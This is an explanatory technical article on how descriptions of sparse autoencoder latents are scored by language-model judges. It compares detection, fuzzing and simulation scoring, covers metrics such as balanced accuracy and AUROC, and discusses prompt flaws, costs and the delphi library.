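# Detection, fuzzing and activation-quantile sampling in scoring descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents

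## What a score for a latent description measures

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network, on a language model's internal activity to break that activity into parts a person can understand, called latents. Each latent is a single number that stays at zero on most text and rises above zero on text of a particular kind, such as idioms, court citations or the word "stop" after "don't". One SAE can have hundreds of thousands of latents, too many to read through by hand, so researchers have a language model write a short description of each. A description's score measures how well another language model can predict, from the description alone, where the latent is active.

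### Latents and sparsity

A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as long lists of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The network's individual units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated kinds of text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning them to overlapping directions in the space of activations. This works only if few concepts are present at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from this hypothesis. An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions.

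Their SAE takes in a vector x of internal activations, 512 numbers long in the case of the small open model Pythia-70M, and computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. The entries of c are the activations of the latents, each row of the matrix M is the direction that belongs to one latent, and x̂ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild x. Training minimises

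‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the latents' activations multiplied by the constant α, so every non-zero latent adds to the loss. Minimising the loss therefore favours rebuilding each vector from a handful of latents and leaving the rest at zero. Other designs impose sparsity directly. For example, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used SAEs with a "TopK" rule that fixes the number of active latents at 32.

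Most SAE latents are rarely active. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used SAEs with 16,000 to 262,000 latents, of which typically fewer than 60 are non-zero on a given token. If 50 out of 131,000 latents are active at a time, the average latent is active on about 0.04% of tokens, and many are active much less often. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, 30% of the latents in a 131,000-latent SAE fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. Paulo and colleagues write in one passage that a latent activates on less than 0.01% of contexts, and in another that most latents activate on less than 0.1% of the dataset.

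### From activations to a tested description

Paulo and colleagues first run the language model and its SAE over a broad sample of web text and record where each latent is non-zero, and how strongly. From these records they get the activating contexts, which are short stretches of text in which the latent is non-zero on at least one token.

A second language model, the explainer, then receives 40 activating contexts for one latent. Each is 32 tokens long, with delimiters around the tokens on which the latent fires and a list of the activation strengths underneath. The explainer has to describe briefly what the contexts have in common. In a worked example in the prompt, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the answer given is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

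In the last step, a judge, also a language model, tests the description on contexts without being told the correct answers. In detection, it decides which whole contexts activate the latent. In fuzzing, it decides whether the tokens marked in a context are the ones on which the latent fires. The description of one latent in the paper refers to verbs and prepositions of movement or change, often a return or a reversal. Given this description, a competent judge should accept a context containing "were forced to retreat" and reject one about frozen pizzas and snacks.

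### Simulation scoring

Scoring descriptions by prediction predates its use on SAEs. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and selected the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token for each neuron. GPT-4 read these excerpts with their activations and wrote a description. Then, as the simulator, GPT-4 read the description and predicted the neuron's activation on every token of excerpts it had not seen.

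The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activations and around 0 if the two are unrelated, so the simulator has to get the pattern right but not the scale. According to the course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the gold standard was a more demanding test, in which the researchers replaced the model's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much its output changed. That test was resource-intensive, and the team mostly used correlation as a proxy.

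Most descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI's announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

Rare activation makes it hard to choose the test text, especially for SAE latents. Cunningham and colleagues, who extended simulation to these latents, tested each description on ten fragments of 64 tokens, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. This mixture is known as top-and-random sampling. They acknowledged that purely random fragments would be preferable in a large enough sample, but 640 random tokens would probably contain no strong activation for any but the most common latents. When they rescored with random fragments alone, the correlations were significantly lower, though their latents still scored higher than the alternatives they tested. Paulo and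 colleagues say that oversampling strong activations introduces bias, which researchers accept because it reduces variance with little computation.

Cunningham and colleagues required the latent's activation to vary within each random fragment, so the latent had to fire somewhere in it. Their scoring therefore could not penalize a description that was far too broad for covering fragments on which the latent never fired.

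A simulation score, like other scores of this kind, depends on many things besides the latent. Lee and colleagues kept the neurons and the simulator fixed and changed only the layout of the explainer's prompt, from a long list of tokens and activation values to plain text followed by a list of the strongest tokens. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, the mean score on randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the layouts did not differ significantly. A score above zero also does not prove that an SAE has learned anything. The randomly initialised baseline SAE in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) had markedly worse correlations than the trained SAEs, but its mean correlation was still clearly non-zero. Paulo and Belrose object to using description scores to measure the SAE itself, because the quality of the description is hard to separate from the interpretability of the latent.

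### The description as a classifier

In a July 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI proposed treating a description as a classifier that sorts contexts into those that activate the latent and those that do not. Its example is a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, since it covers every activating context but also many others. "Stop after don't" is too narrow. It covers only activating contexts but misses those with "won't". Simulation catches the second mistake more readily than the first, because a simulator given the broad description could mark "stop" wherever it occurs and still reach a high correlation.

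Paulo and colleagues, several of whom worked on the post, give a statistical argument for the same view. They argue that SAE latents are so sparse that a predictor could capture most of the variance with only two outputs, the latent's mean non-zero activation where it predicts the latent will fire and zero everywhere else. Statisticians often model data with many excess zeros in a similar way, using one component for the zeros and a separate distribution for the rest.

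The argument is easy to check. Let p be the share of tokens on which the latent fires, μ its mean activation on those tokens, and σ² the variance of its activation on those tokens. The total variance is then

p(1 − p)μ² + pσ²

The first term comes from whether the latent fires, the second from how strongly it fires when it does. A two-valued predictor that makes no mistakes captures the first term, which is a share of

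(1 − p)μ² / ((1 − p)μ² + σ²)

As p shrinks towards zero, this share grows towards μ² / (μ² + σ²), which is 80% if σ is half of μ and 50% if σ equals μ. Sparsity therefore supports the claim about "most of the variance", but the claim also requires the standard deviation of the activation strengths to be less than their mean.

The classifier view drops the second term. A judge that answers yes or no gets no credit for knowing that one context activates the latent ten times as strongly as another, and there is some evidence that such differences are meaningful. Paulo and Belrose ranked each latent's activating contexts by strength and divided them into deciles. They showed Llama 3.1 70b five contexts that activated the same latent, four from one decile and one from another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With four contexts from the strongest decile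 and one from the weakest, the model succeeded 51% of the time. With four from the weakest and one from the strongest, it succeeded only about 13% of the time, so strength does not behave like a simple scale. But the 51% is hard to reconcile with the idea that most latents only indicate whether a single concept is present.

Treating a description as a classifier has the advantage of testing it on contexts where the latent does not fire. These contexts make up nearly all text, and a description that cannot distinguish them from activating ones is of little use for finding where the latent fires. Yes-or-no answers also take much less compute to collect than a prediction for every token.

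### Counting the judge's answers

Suppose a judge labels 100 activating contexts and 100 non-activating examples (text in which the latent is zero on every token). The counts below are invented.

| | Judge labels it activating | Judge labels it non-activating |
|---|---|---|
| Activating contexts (100) | 70 | 30 |
| Non-activating examples (100) | 10 | 90 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of activating contexts that the judge labels as activating, here 70 out of 100, or 0.70. Specificity is the share of non-activating examples that the judge labels as non-activating, here 0.90. The too-narrow description of the "stop" latent would lower sensitivity. The too-broad one would lower specificity if the non-activating examples include some other uses of "stop".

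Precision is the share of contexts labelled activating that really are. The judge labelled 80 contexts activating and was right about 70, so its precision is 0.875. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, precision depends on how common activating contexts are in the test. If only one context in 1,000 were activating, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would correctly label 70 out of 100,000 contexts as activating and wrongly label 9,990 others, for a precision of about 0.007.

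Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.80 in the example. It corrects for unequal group sizes. EleutherAI's detection test used 50 activating contexts and 20 non-activating ones per latent, so a judge that always answered "activating" would be right 71% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

Some tests give each context a graded number instead of a yes or no, so any cut-off between the two labels is arbitrary. The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen activating context gets a higher number than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Besides detection and fuzzing, Paulo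 and colleagues propose three other scoring methods. Embedding scoring measures the similarity between description and context in a text-embedding model. Surprisal scoring tests whether the description helps a language model predict activating text. Intervention scoring measures how well the description fits what the model writes when researchers alter the latent.

### Examples for the explainer and examples for the test

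Every score depends on two sets of text, one from which the explainer writes the description and one to which the judge applies it. For each set, researchers can independently choose to sample only the strongest activations (top-activation sampling), sample at random from all activating contexts, or take a fixed number of contexts from each band of activation strength (quantile sampling).

The contexts shown to the explainer affect what the description covers, while those used in the test determine which mistakes can lower the score, so the two selections need separate names. Suppose the "stop" latent fires strongly after "don't" and weakly after "won't". An explainer that sees only the strongest contexts will probably write "stop after don't". If the activating test contexts also come only from the top, the judge accepts all of them and sensitivity is perfect. A test across the whole activation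 range would reveal that the description omits "won't". If the explainer instead sees the whole range and includes "won't", the top-only test still gives perfect sensitivity, so it can't distinguish the better description from the worse one.

In their comparisons, Paulo and colleagues vary how they pick the explainer's 40 examples but hold the test fixed at 100 activating contexts, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones. The earlier protocol of Cunningham and colleagues favored strong activations in both the explainer's examples and the test. The explainer saw five of the 20 most strongly activating fragments, and half of the test fragments were highly activating.

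## Detection: can a judge pick out the activating contexts?

In a detection test, the judge sees a few contexts at a time as plain text, with no activation strengths and no marks on the tokens where the latent fires.

### The procedure

Paulo and colleagues run the language model on 256-token sequences, record the latents' activations, and use 32-token contexts. The active tokens can be anywhere in a context. For each latent, they shuffle 200 test contexts, half of which activate the latent, and give the judge five at a time, for a total of 40 prompts.

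Each prompt begins by telling the judge to act as a linguistics researcher, read the description of a "feature of text", and determine which of the examples have that feature. The judge must reply with only a Python list containing a 1 or a 0 for each example. The prompt then gives several few-shot examples, which are solved instances of the task, and ends with the description under test and its five contexts.

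One of the few-shot examples has the description "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position." The correct reply is [1,0,0,0,1].

| Context (shortened) | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski had his boss" | 1 |
| "names of months used in The Lord of the Rings" | 0 |
| "LSU defensive end Isaiah Washington (94) speaks to the" | 0 |
| "is generally not eligible for ads" | 0 |
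| "tackle Byron Bell at tackle and guard Amini" | 1 |

The third and fifth answers are hard to reconcile with the description. A defensive end, a tackle and a guard are all football positions, but none is a tight end. A judge would accept both contexts if it read the description loosely and reject both if it read it strictly. The example shows the reply format well enough, but it leaves unclear how literally to take a description.

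The printed instructions also include a line that belongs to fuzzing. The judge is to return 1 if the sentence is "correctly labeled" and 0 if "the tokens are mislabeled", although no tokens in a detection prompt are labeled. The same line appears in the fuzzing prompt, where some tokens are marked, so it was probably copied from there. A capable judge will probably ignore the mistake because the rest of the prompt makes the task clear, but anyone who reuses the prompt should replace the line with an instruction to return 1 if the example has the feature and 0 if it does not.

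Paulo and colleagues give each of the five contexts the same probability of being activating, independently of the others, so any number of them can be activating. If every prompt contained exactly two activating contexts, the judge could pick the two most likely ones without deciding whether any of the five fits the description.

### From answers to a score

Suppose the correct answers to one prompt are [1,0,1,1,0] and the judge replies [1,0,0,1,0]. The judge recognises two activating contexts, misses one, and correctly rejects both non-activating ones. The researchers add up these counts over all 40 prompts. With the invented counts used earlier, the judge correctly classifies 70 of the 100 activating contexts and 90 of the 100 non-activating ones, so balanced accuracy is (0.70 + 0.90)/2 = 0.80.

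Paulo and colleagues report a median detection score of 0.74 for descriptions of latents from a 131,000-latent SAE trained on Google's open model Gemma 2 9b. The middle half of the scores ran from 0.63 to 0.85. When they gave the judge a random description instead of the latent's own, the median was 0.51. A score of 0.80 is therefore above the median but not unusual.

It is also an estimate from a limited sample. If the judge's answers are independent of one another, the standard error of balanced accuracy is

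½ √( s(1 − s)/n₁ + t(1 − t)/n₀ )

where s is sensitivity, t is specificity, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of activating and non-activating contexts. For the example this comes to 0.027, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.85. With only five contexts of each kind, the standard error would be 0.12, and the score could hardly separate a good description from a mediocre one. The real uncertainty may be somewhat larger, because five answers share a prompt and can influence each other.

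### Graded scores from token probabilities

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure the judge was. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, so each position in the list has a probability p₁ for "1" and p₀ for "0". The ratio p₁/(p₁ + p₀) can be used as a graded answer for that context.

Suppose the judge assigns values of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40 to three activating contexts, and 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05 to three non-activating ones. If it answers "1" whenever the value is above 0.5, its only mistake is missing the activating context at 0.40, so its balanced accuracy is 0.83. Pairing every activating context with every non-activating one gives nine pairs. The activating context has the higher value in eight of them, so the AUROC is 0.89.

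The difference matters more for a judge that rarely answers yes. If every value in the example were half as large, all six would fall below 0.5 and the judge would reject every context. Balanced accuracy would drop to 0.5, the same as guessing. The AUROC would still be 0.89, because halving the values doesn't change the order of the contexts.

Paulo and colleagues say that using token probabilities would likely improve both detection and fuzzing, but they base their reported scores on yes-or-no answers. The judge writes its five digits in order, however, so the probability of the last digit depends partly on the four before it. Asking about one context at a time would remove this dependence, but the prompt would have to repeat the instructions and few-shot examples for each context, so the judge would process several times as many tokens.

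### What the judge does not have to locate

Detection is more "forgiving" than simulation, in Paulo and colleagues' word, because the judge only has to recognise the right kind of context, without having to identify which token activates the latent.

A latent might fire on the word "end" in "tight end". One description could attribute the activation to "end", another to "tight", and a third to the name of the player that follows. Only the first is correct, but the judge would accept much the same contexts under all three, so their detection scores would be about the same. A high detection score is therefore evidence that a description picks out the right passages, but not that it identifies the right word within them. Fuzzing addresses this gap.

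The correlations between scoring methods fit this account. Paulo and colleagues scored 800 descriptions with each of their methods and compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the descriptions in the same order. Detection correlated more strongly with embedding scoring (0.71), which also treats each context as a whole, than with simulation (0.44), which depends on finding the right tokens.

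Ignoring which tokens are active does not seem to reduce detection's agreement with human ratings much. In the same paper, people rated how well descriptions fitted contexts on a four-point scale, covering 700 contexts and 81 descriptions. The correlation with these ratings was 0.59 for detection and 0.60 for simulation, a difference too small to be meaningful with 81 descriptions. The top rating required the description to account for the active tokens, so people were not judging only whether it matched the general subject of the text.

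Detection can also score a description lower than a token-level test would. A description such as "forms of the verb 'to be'" may correctly describe the tokens a latent fires on and still be nearly useless for detection, because most contexts contain such a verb whether or not the latent fires on it.

### Context length

An over-broad description is more likely to match a non-activating context when the context is longer. Suppose a description covers a kind of token that makes up 1% of all text, but the latent fires on only a small fraction of those tokens. If these tokens were scattered at random, at least one would appear in 28% of 32-token contexts, 47% of 64-token contexts and 92% of 256-token contexts. The judge has reason to accept all of these contexts, so the description's specificity falls as contexts get longer, even though the latent and the description stay the same. Detection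 scores are therefore hard to compare if the researchers used contexts of different lengths.

Short contexts have the opposite drawback: they leave out text that the judge may need. A latent's activation on a token can depend on anything the model has read up to that point, which is as many as 256 tokens in this setup, but the judge sees only 32. For example, a latent might fire on a surname only if the person appeared earlier in the article. Most 32-token contexts would not include the earlier mention, so even a judge with a perfect description would have to guess. The explainer sees contexts of the same length, so it probably would not have found the right description.

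Paulo and colleagues consider 32 tokens enough for most latents, but they expect their pipeline to poorly describe latents that depend on longer text, and they leave those for future work. Longer contexts would force them either to show the explainer fewer examples or to pay for a stronger model. The scores did not change significantly when they varied the context length, but a small group of latents could do much worse without noticeably changing the typical score.

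There is some indirect evidence on the size of this group. In the 131,000-latent Gemma SAE, 15% of latents never fired on stretches of 256 tokens, but only 5% never fired on stretches of 1,024, the length used to train the SAE. When Paulo and colleagues kept the stretches at 256 tokens and switched to a dataset closer to the SAE's training data, the share that never fired fell to 1%. Nearly all the latents can therefore fire within 256 tokens given the right text, so the drop from 15% to 5% doesn't mean that one latent in ten needs more. It is not known how many need more than 32 tokens.

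### What detection costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of testing 100,000 latents on 100 contexts each.

| Method | Input tokens per latent | Of which reusable | Output tokens per latent | Cost with Llama 3.1 70b | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 11,900 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 14,200 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 87,500 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
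| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 451,000 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The reusable tokens are parts of the prompt that a provider can store instead of processing them each time. The dollar figures include no discount for this. They also cover only half of the 200 contexts in the full test described above. The full test would cost about $1,180 with Llama.

In token-by-token simulation, the simulator generates a prediction for each token. The all-at-once version instead reads the predictions from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens already in the prompt. Providers of the leading closed models do not release those probabilities, so the $31,500 figure for Claude is hypothetical.

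With Llama, detection costs about a sixth as much as all-at-once simulation and about a thirtieth as much as token-by-token simulation. Paulo and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would show a larger gap, because a researcher could use the cheaper Llama for detection but would want Claude for simulation. The two models gave the same descriptions similar detection scores, with medians of 0.74 for Llama and 0.72 for Claude, but Claude was the better simulator, with a median correlation of 0.33 against Llama's 0.29. Only token-by-token simulation works with Claude, so the choice is between $588 for detection with Llama and $219,100 for simulation with Claude, a factor of about 370.

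Part of the saving comes from the judge's short replies. A list like [1,0,0,0,1] takes about 12 tokens and labels five contexts, which is 2.4 output tokens per context, compared with 467 for token-by-token simulation. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens and take longer because the model produces them one at a time. In EleutherAI's measurements on a single graphics card, testing five contexts took 4.3 seconds with detection or fuzzing and 74 seconds with simulation, although some of the difference came from the software that forced the simulator to produce valid output.

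But prompt length matters at least as much. All-at-once simulation produces almost no output and still costs six times as much as detection, because its prompts are so long. For the price of simulating 100 contexts token by token with Llama, a researcher could run detection on about 3,200. This makes it affordable to test a description on weak and middling activations as well as the strongest ones.

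The table gives no date for its prices, but its totals imply about $0.34 per million input tokens for Llama, and $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude. EleutherAI's blog post, which uses prices from July 30, 2024, estimates that testing a million latents on five contexts each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $2,540 by detection or fuzzing and $96,000 by simulation. Rescaled to 100,000 latents and 100 contexts each, that is about $5,100 and $192,000, close to the table's totals. The dollar amounts therefore reflect the models and prices of 2024. The token counts will stay accurate longer, since they depend mainly on the layout of the prompts.

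Testing descriptions costs much more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing them at $200 per million latents, which looks low. Forty contexts of 32 tokens are 1,280 tokens, which would cost about $435 per million latents at the table's implied price, before counting any instructions. Even at that higher figure, detection on 100 contexts would cost over ten times as much.

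### Current implementations

EleutherAI maintains the code as an open-source library named delphi. A post on the forum LessWrong, *automating interpretability with agents 2*, calls it the current standard for labelling SAE latents. The scripts that reproduce the paper are in a separate legacy branch, and according to the documentation of delphi 0.1.3, the main version may work differently.

The example command in the documentation runs only detection. This is defensible if a researcher wants a single score, since detection was the most stable of the four metrics compared in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. The command collects activations over 10 million tokens, as in the paper, but from a different text dataset. It uses a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70b to describe 100 latents.

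The library also summarises the results differently, with a confusion matrix (a table of right and wrong answers for each group) and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity). In the worked example, precision is 0.875 and sensitivity is 0.70, so F1 is 0.78, close to the balanced accuracy of 0.80. But a judge that accepts every context has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 whatever the group sizes, while its F1 is 0.67 with equal groups and 0.83 with the 50 activating and 20 non-activating contexts of EleutherAI's 2024 test. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the confusion matrix, is therefore the better measure for comparing a delphi run with the paper.

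Another departure is an option to use harder non-activating examples, which delphi finds by searching for text similar in meaning to the activating contexts. Turning it on also gives the explainer non-activating examples alongside the activating ones, so a resulting change in the score could come from the harder test, the different description or both.

*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark covering more than 200 SAEs, uses "detection" in a different sense from the one in this section. Its "concept detection" category measures how well individual latents correspond to meaningful concepts. A separate category, interpretability, measures how comprehensible the latents are through automated evaluation by a language model.

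## Fuzzing: can a judge tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones?

In detection, a judge can accept all the right passages without knowing which words in them activate the latent. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the description. The name comes from software testing, where engineers feed a program random or malformed input to expose its faults. EleutherAI meant wrongly marked text to expose a description's faults in the same way.

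### What the judge sees

Paulo and colleagues put double angle brackets around the marked tokens. In the prompt, they warn the judge that some examples may be mislabeled and tell it to count an example as correct only if every token inside the brackets fits the description. As in detection, each prompt contains five shuffled contexts, and the judge replies with a list of ones and zeros.

One of the few-shot examples reuses the detection prompt's football description, "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position." The marked tokens are in bold here.

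| Context (shortened) | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| "Patriots **tight end** Rob Gronkowski had his boss" | 1 |
| "know this **about** offensive line coaches: they are large, demanding **men**" | 0 |
| "LSU **defensive** end Isaiah Washington (94) speaks **to the**" | 0 |
| "**running backs**," he said. .. Defensive **end** | 1 |
| "namely **tackle** Byron Bell at **tackle** and **guard** Amini" | 1 |

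In the third context, "defensive" is part of the name of a position but "to the" is not, so the answer is 0. In the fourth, the "end" of "Defensive end" counts as correctly marked, although the detection prompt labels a passage about a defensive end as non-activating under the same description. A judge never sees both prompts at once, so the contradiction does little harm, but it would be better to make the examples agree before reusing the prompts.

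The every-token rule makes the score depend on how many tokens the latent fires on. Suppose the judge accepts each correctly marked token as fitting the description 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will accept 95% of contexts with one marked token, but only 77% of contexts with five (0.95⁵). A latent that fires on long phrases, or on stray commas and articles next to the words that matter, can therefore get a low sensitivity even with a good description. Wrong marks become easier to reject as their number grows. If 30% of random tokens fit a vague description, the judge will accept a single wrong mark 30% of the time, but three together less than 3% of the time.

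For the 131,000-latent Gemma SAE, Paulo and colleagues report a median fuzzing score of 0.76, with the middle half of the scores between 0.67 and 0.86. The median was 0.51 for random descriptions and 0.55 for latents from an SAE with random, untrained weights. These figures are all close to those for detection, but interpreting them requires knowing how the researchers made the wrong markings.

### Where the wrong marks go

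To make a correctly marked context, researchers mark the tokens on which the latent fires. For a wrongly marked one, they can put the marks in text that activates the latent or in text that does not.

In its July 2024 post, EleutherAI used only activating contexts. The team drew seven from each activation decile, marked five correctly, and marked random tokens on which the latent was zero in the other two. Each latent therefore had 50 correctly marked contexts and 20 wrongly marked ones. Each wrongly marked context had as many marks as the average number of marked tokens across all the examples.

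Later work puts the wrong marks in non-activating contexts. Paulo and colleagues do not state this in their account of fuzzing, but two details suggest it. They computed their scores from 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts, and when discussing a latent that fires on URLs, they describe the wrongly marked examples as highlighted text that is not a link. According to the *eleuther_fuzz* page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents, the test marks random tokens in non-activating contexts, in the same proportion as in activating ones. This is the default in EleutherAI's delphi library. An alternative setting called "active" marks non-activating tokens in activating contexts, as the 2024 post did.

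The printed prompt still fits the older method better. It states that all the examples contain the feature, which is false for half of them when the wrong marks are in non-activating text. The two wrongly marked contexts in the few-shot example are also about football, so they show a kind of mistake that is rare in the default test. A researcher who uses the default should remove the false statement and add a wrongly marked example on an unrelated subject.

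Both methods match the number of marks, so the judge can't spot a wrong marking by counting, but they do not match the arrangement. Many latents fire on several adjacent tokens, while random marks are usually scattered. Three marks placed at random in a 32-token context form an unbroken run only 0.6% of the time. A judge could in principle use this clue without understanding the description. The median of 0.51 for random descriptions suggests that judges do not rely on it much, but the evidence is weak because a judge given an unsuitable description may reject everything.

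### Why the two methods test different things

For example, suppose the explainer wrongly describes the latent that fires on "end" in "tight end" as "names of American football players". A strict judge will reject the correctly marked contexts, because "end" is not a name, and the description will score low under either method. A lenient judge may ignore the marks and accept any passage about football players.

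The lenient judge gets a perfect score when the wrong marks are in non-activating text. It accepts the football passages and rejects the marked passages about frozen pizza or court procedure, as in a detection test. The judge is forced to use the marks only when the wrong marks are in activating text. Every passage is then about football and the lenient judge accepts them all, so its sensitivity is 1, its specificity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

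The default method has the advantage of checking whether the judge can reject unrelated text, which fuzzing can't check if every context activates the latent. But detection already checks this, so a researcher who runs both tests learns more from fuzzing with the "active" setting, provided the judge can do the task.

Neither method is good at catching a description that names the right token but leaves out the context the latent needs. For example, if the latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" is described as "the word stop", the judge accepts every correct marking. To expose the mistake, the test would have to mark a "stop" on which the latent does not fire, such as the one in "bus stop". Random marking will almost never do this. EleutherAI suggested more deliberate ways of making wrong examples. One was to replace the activating tokens with synonyms that do not activate the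 latent. Another was to rewrite the relevant surrounding text with a masked language model, which fills in blanked-out words, before adding the marks.

### Judges that accepted wrong marks

When the EleutherAI team inspected individual latents by hand, detection and fuzzing largely agreed on activating contexts, but the team wrote that fuzzing "utterly fails" on wrongly marked contexts. The post gives no separate error rate for these. Accepting wrong markings lowers balanced accuracy. For example, a judge that accepts 80% of the correct markings and 70% of the wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.55. If it accepts 90% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones, its sensitivity is higher but its balanced accuracy is still 0.55.

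The team hypothesized that the task might be too hard for the judge, Llama 3 70b. They called this concerning because the wrong marks were on random tokens, which should be among the easiest mistakes to notice. They proposed testing whether more few-shot examples or a stronger model would help.

The descriptions may also be part of the problem. The explainer is prompted to describe the features that the examples have in common, and it often describes the subject of a passage without saying which words activate the latent. Given "common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment", a judge can tell that "the moon" is a plausible mark and "he was" is not. But a description of texts about food gives the judge no good reason to prefer "leftovers" to "ate" or even to "the". A stronger judge would not help, because the description lacks the necessary information.

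The later median of 0.76 comes from a test in which judges can reject most wrong markings by recognising that the text is about something else, so it doesn't show that they have overcome the failure. To check whether a judge uses the marks, a researcher can run delphi's "active" setting on a few latents whose active tokens are obvious and look at specificity alone. If specificity is near zero even for these latents, the judge or the prompt is at fault.

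### Two latents on which the tests disagree

Paulo and colleagues describe several latents whose scores differ sharply between tests. One is described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", with a note that the tone is often formal or descriptive. Its fuzzing score is 0.90 and its detection score is 0.43.

The latent fires on "is needed" in "This is needed because Magento" and on "is" in "For instance, this is technically correct syntax". When these words are marked, the judge identifies them as linking verbs and correctly accepts the examples. Without the marks, it rejects both passages and wrongly accepts others where the latent does not fire, including one with the words "larger issues down the road is better in the long run". Nearly every English passage has a verb that could fit the description. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the description is specific enough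 about the tokens but too vague about their context.

A judge that is guessing can get a detection score of 0.43. With 100 contexts of each kind, the standard error of such a judge's score is about 0.035, so 0.43 is two standard errors below 0.5. Among hundreds of descriptions, some will score that low by chance. It is safer to conclude that the description was useless for detection than that it misled the judge.

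In both quoted activating passages, the verb comes directly after "this", which the description does not mention. Two passages are too few to establish a pattern, but the revised description "forms of 'to be' after 'this'" is worth testing. If the revised description is right, the detection score should rise substantially, while the fuzzing score, already 0.90, should change little.

The other latent fires on parts of web addresses. Its description refers to "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", the parts of an address that request particular data or actions. The fuzzing score is 0.97, but the simulation score is 0.19. A simulator has to predict which pieces of the address activate the latent, and the description doesn't specify them. The fuzzing judge only has to accept marked links and reject marked text that contains no link, which is much easier.

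The 0.97 is therefore partly due to where the wrong marks were. If the test had marked tokens in the same addresses on which the latent didn't fire, the judge would have faced much the same problem as the simulator, and its score would probably have been far lower. A high fuzzing score with the default setting may mean only that the description identifies the right stretch of text, even if the latent fires on just a few tokens within it.

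### Agreement with other scores

Cases like these are exceptions to a fairly strong pattern. Paulo and colleagues scored 800 descriptions of latents from four layers of Gemma 2 9b, using Llama 3.1 70b as judge and simulator. The Spearman correlations between the scores were as follows.

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 |
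| Simulation | | | 0.28 |

Fuzzing falls between the methods that depend on individual tokens and those that treat a passage as a whole. Paulo and colleagues attribute its similarity to simulation to the sparsity of the latents. When a latent is zero on almost every token, predicting its activations mostly means finding the few tokens where it is nonzero, and in fuzzing the judge decides whether those are the tokens that have been marked.

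The published figures also show how much detection adds to fuzzing as a predictor of the simulation score. A partial correlation measures how closely two scores are related among descriptions that are equal on a third. For detection (D) and simulation (S) with fuzzing (F) held fixed, it is

(r_DS − r_DF · r_FS) / √((1 − r_DF²)(1 − r_FS²))

With r_DS = 0.44, r_DF = 0.73 and r_FS = 0.75, the partial correlation between detection and simulation is −0.24 with fuzzing held fixed, and the partial correlation between fuzzing and simulation is 0.70 with detection held fixed. Among descriptions with the same fuzzing score, those that do better on detection therefore tend to do slightly worse on simulation. This is probably because a description can reach a given fuzzing score either by naming the right tokens or by identifying the right passages, and simulation scores depend mainly on the tokens.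 There is no reason to average detection into the fuzzing score if the aim is a substitute for simulation that takes less compute.

Some of the disagreement between fuzzing and simulation scores comes from the simulator's mistakes. When Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator for 100 latents, the correlation with simulation rose from 0.69 to 0.75 for fuzzing and from 0.31 to 0.38 for detection.

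In the 2024 post, the average of detection and fuzzing scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, but detection and fuzzing were uncorrelated with each other for descriptions that the explainer wrote from random samples of activating contexts. The change in the wrong markings may explain part of the difference from the later figure of 0.73. If wrong marks are in non-activating text, a judge can use the same knowledge of the subject to reject negative examples in both tests, which raises the correlation between the scores. The two studies also used different models, SAEs and numbers of examples, so the figures alone can't show how large this effect is.

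### Agreement with human ratings

Fuzzing scores also correlated most strongly with the human ratings that Paulo and colleagues collected, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.
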